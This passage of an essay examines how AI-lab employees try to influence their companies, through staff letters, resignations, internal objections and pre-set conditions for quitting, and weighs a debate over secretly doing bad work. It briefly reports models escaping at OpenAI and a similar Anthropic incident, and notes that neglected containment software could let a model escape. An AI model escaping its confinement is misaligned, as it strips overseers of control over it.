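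Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dismissed the warning as the product of a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also mentions that Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, responded quickly. Coxon clearly changed what people talked about that week, but it is much less clear whether this changed what either company built.

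Hubinger's support can be read in two ways. An employee who can publicly say that his company has no plan for making superintelligence safe, and keep his job, has more freedom than most. But like Johnson's doubters, he may have colleagues who have got used to hearing him. An outsider could tell the difference by looking for a decision that went his way.

A few days after Coxon's posts, two safety researchers announced that they had left DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai called for companies to slow down and accept more scrutiny. Josh Engels had moved to the evaluator METR, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that Engels had left three weeks before his announcement, so Coxon's posts could not have prompted his departure.

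### Did the staff letter lead to the calls for a slowdown?

The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay urging the industry to slow its most advanced work. According to Free Press Journal, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the appeal. In November Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", in which he proposed laws to slow the frontier labs but opposed a general pause.

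The similar titles suggest that Amodei had the letter in mind, but nothing public shows that it changed his view. He had signed it, so he already agreed with it in July. The escape of OpenAI's models that summer could have prompted both the letter and the essay, and Anthropic disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. Coxon resigned after the letter and only days before the essay, and his resignation could have influenced the essay's timing as much as the letter did.

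The letter may still have mattered. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown alone risks looking as if he is losing the race, and he can speak more safely once hundreds of his rivals' employees have said much the same. Evidence that this happened would have to come from Amodei's explanation of why he spoke when he did, or from drafts and messages from the weeks between. The letter is also a poor test of whether staff can change their employers' minds. Senior executives signed it, and it asked the government to act, so employees who wanted to sign had much less to fear than those who asked Pichai to turn down a contract.

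### Successes and failures that nobody hears about

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, recalls a discussion of the company's draft rules for dangerous models. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included models that could help cause millions of deaths, but didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a model. One senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the two highest levels of risk unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise.

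This is a success, and outsiders know the details because Saunders later resigned and described them. He was still uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers. Many or all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion eventually left too, so fewer people remained to object if the company wanted to weaken the promise.

An internal ethics review may have led Google to withdraw in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg saw records of the review, which took place before the withdrawal, but Google officially cited a lack of resources. If reporters hadn't seen those records, outsiders would have had no reason to credit the reviewers.

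Failures stay hidden as well. An employee who objects once, gets a vague answer and decides to focus on her work doesn't write a resignation letter. Others never object because they have seen what happened to a colleague who did. Some weaken a demand before making it, as Turner's group did with surveillance of foreigners, and the public sees only the weaker version.

Suppose that 100 employees object to something and 15 get what they asked for, a success rate of 15%. Of the other 85, 10 resign publicly and 75 drop the subject. Reporters hear about the 10 resignations and one of the successes, so to them objecting seems to work about 9% of the time. A recruiter at the company who knows about all 15 successes and the 10 resignations, but never noticed the people who gave up, can honestly tell an applicant that objections succeed 60% of the time.

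An applicant should therefore ask both current and former employees about particular decisions. The known cases also suggest which decisions are easier to change. Saunders and his colleagues won a promise about models that didn't yet exist, and the Google reviewers may have stopped a single contest entry. Turner, by contrast, was trying to stop a deal that the government badly wanted, soon after the government had punished a rival for refusing.

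### Staying and doing bad work

After OpenAI reached its own Pentagon deal at the end of February 2026, the LessWrong post *OpenAI employees* argued that staff needn't resign but are obliged to stop doing good work. It says they should overlook bugs, leave the AI's code unreviewed, sit happily through pointless meetings and take up office politics. If something breaks, it adds, they can blame a colleague who has already quit. It argues that the worst that can happen is dismissal, and that someone with OpenAI on her CV can easily find another job.

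Several commenters thought this dishonourable. One argued that every contract includes an unspoken promise not to use it to harm the other party, and that an employee who can no longer keep that promise should leave. Another replied that employees sell certain work for pay and don't promise to serve the chief executive's every wish. The post's defenders added that OpenAI had broken the bargain first, because it recruited people to a charitable project that became a business and then a military supplier. The first critic called this a fair point. But if OpenAI did mislead its staff, they are free to stop working, which doesn't obviously entitle them to draw a salary while pretending to work.

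The commenters also distinguished secret sabotage from working to rule, an old union tactic in which people do only what their contracts require. An engineer who tells her manager that she will work her contracted hours and won't touch the military project is withholding effort honestly. The manager can argue with her, move her or dismiss her. If she pretends not to see the bugs instead, he will probably think she is lazy, and he won't learn that she objects.

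One commenter wanted to allow any delaying tactic that doesn't require an outright lie, such as those in an American sabotage manual from the Second World War, which advises office workers to refer every decision to a committee. Someone who does this to ruin a project says nothing false, but she still relies on her colleagues thinking that she is trying to help.

Bad work can also be dangerous, because it is hard to be careless about only the harmful parts of a system when other people rely on all of it. An engineer who overlooks a fault in a billing system costs OpenAI some money, but one who overlooks a fault in the software that confines a model during testing may help the model escape. A commenter called holding back on alignment research one of the worst things an employee could do, and warned that slowing OpenAI might let a less careful company win.

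Secret resistance is easier to defend for people who can't leave, such as forced labourers in a wartime arms factory. A commenter on Turner's essay recommended it to technology companies under pressure from Washington, citing Bulgaria, which was allied with Nazi Germany but let "logistical and administrative issues" delay the deportation of its Jews. Turner replied that Google had promised to adapt its safety settings for the military and that he knew of no executive who wanted to resist. Bulgaria's history also doesn't support the advice very well. The country handed over more than 11,000 Jews from territory it occupied, and Jews in Bulgaria proper survived largely because members of parliament and Orthodox bishops protested openly in 1943.

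### Deciding in advance when to leave

Saunders thinks companies racing to build powerful AI should write down the conditions under which they would stop. An employee can likewise write down the conditions under which she would quit. He lists some warning signs, including managers who withhold information from her, exclude her from decisions or never seriously consider alternatives. He thinks that if she sees these signs and can't uphold her principles, the safest default is to leave.

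If an employee decides early what would make her quit, she can compare the company's explanations with that condition when a bonus or a promotion makes them sound more convincing. It helps to tell a friend. When Turner joined DeepMind, one friend offered to think him "a massive jerk" if he ever did anything selfish because of his Google shares. If her manager also knows the condition and believes she means it, her objections can have more influence while she is still there.

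An employee who promises to resign under a certain condition has to choose one she will be able to observe. An engineer who promises to leave if the army uses her model to choose targets may never find out, because the army runs it on classified systems. She would do better to promise to leave if the company signs a contract allowing that use. "I will go if the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, since she can always decide that it hasn't quite happened yet. "I will resign within a month if we release a model that the safety team has called too dangerous in writing" is much harder to explain away. The 2018 weapons pledge was similarly vague, because it didn't say whether working for a company that sells unrestricted AI to an army counts as support.

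Hassabis objects that people who decide years in advance what would make them resign will probably choose the wrong conditions. He has a point, since an employee could resign over a condition that no longer matters just when she was about to prevent something worse. She can allow for this by reviewing her conditions every year and explaining any change to a friend who knows about them. If she relaxes a condition just as the company is about to break it, the friend should be suspicious.

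She also needs to be able to afford to leave and be free to explain why. Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly. He spoke out because the company's old ban on criticism by departing staff, which put shares worth millions of dollars at risk, destroyed his trust in it. An applicant can ask to see the exit terms before she accepts the job, when she has the least to lose by refusing them.

An employee who sets a condition for leaving limits how long she will help with something she thinks is wrong. The condition can't make the company behave better, and her departure may have little effect if she is easy to replace. Turner's resignation ended his work for the company that signed the Pentagon contract, but it didn't change the contract.
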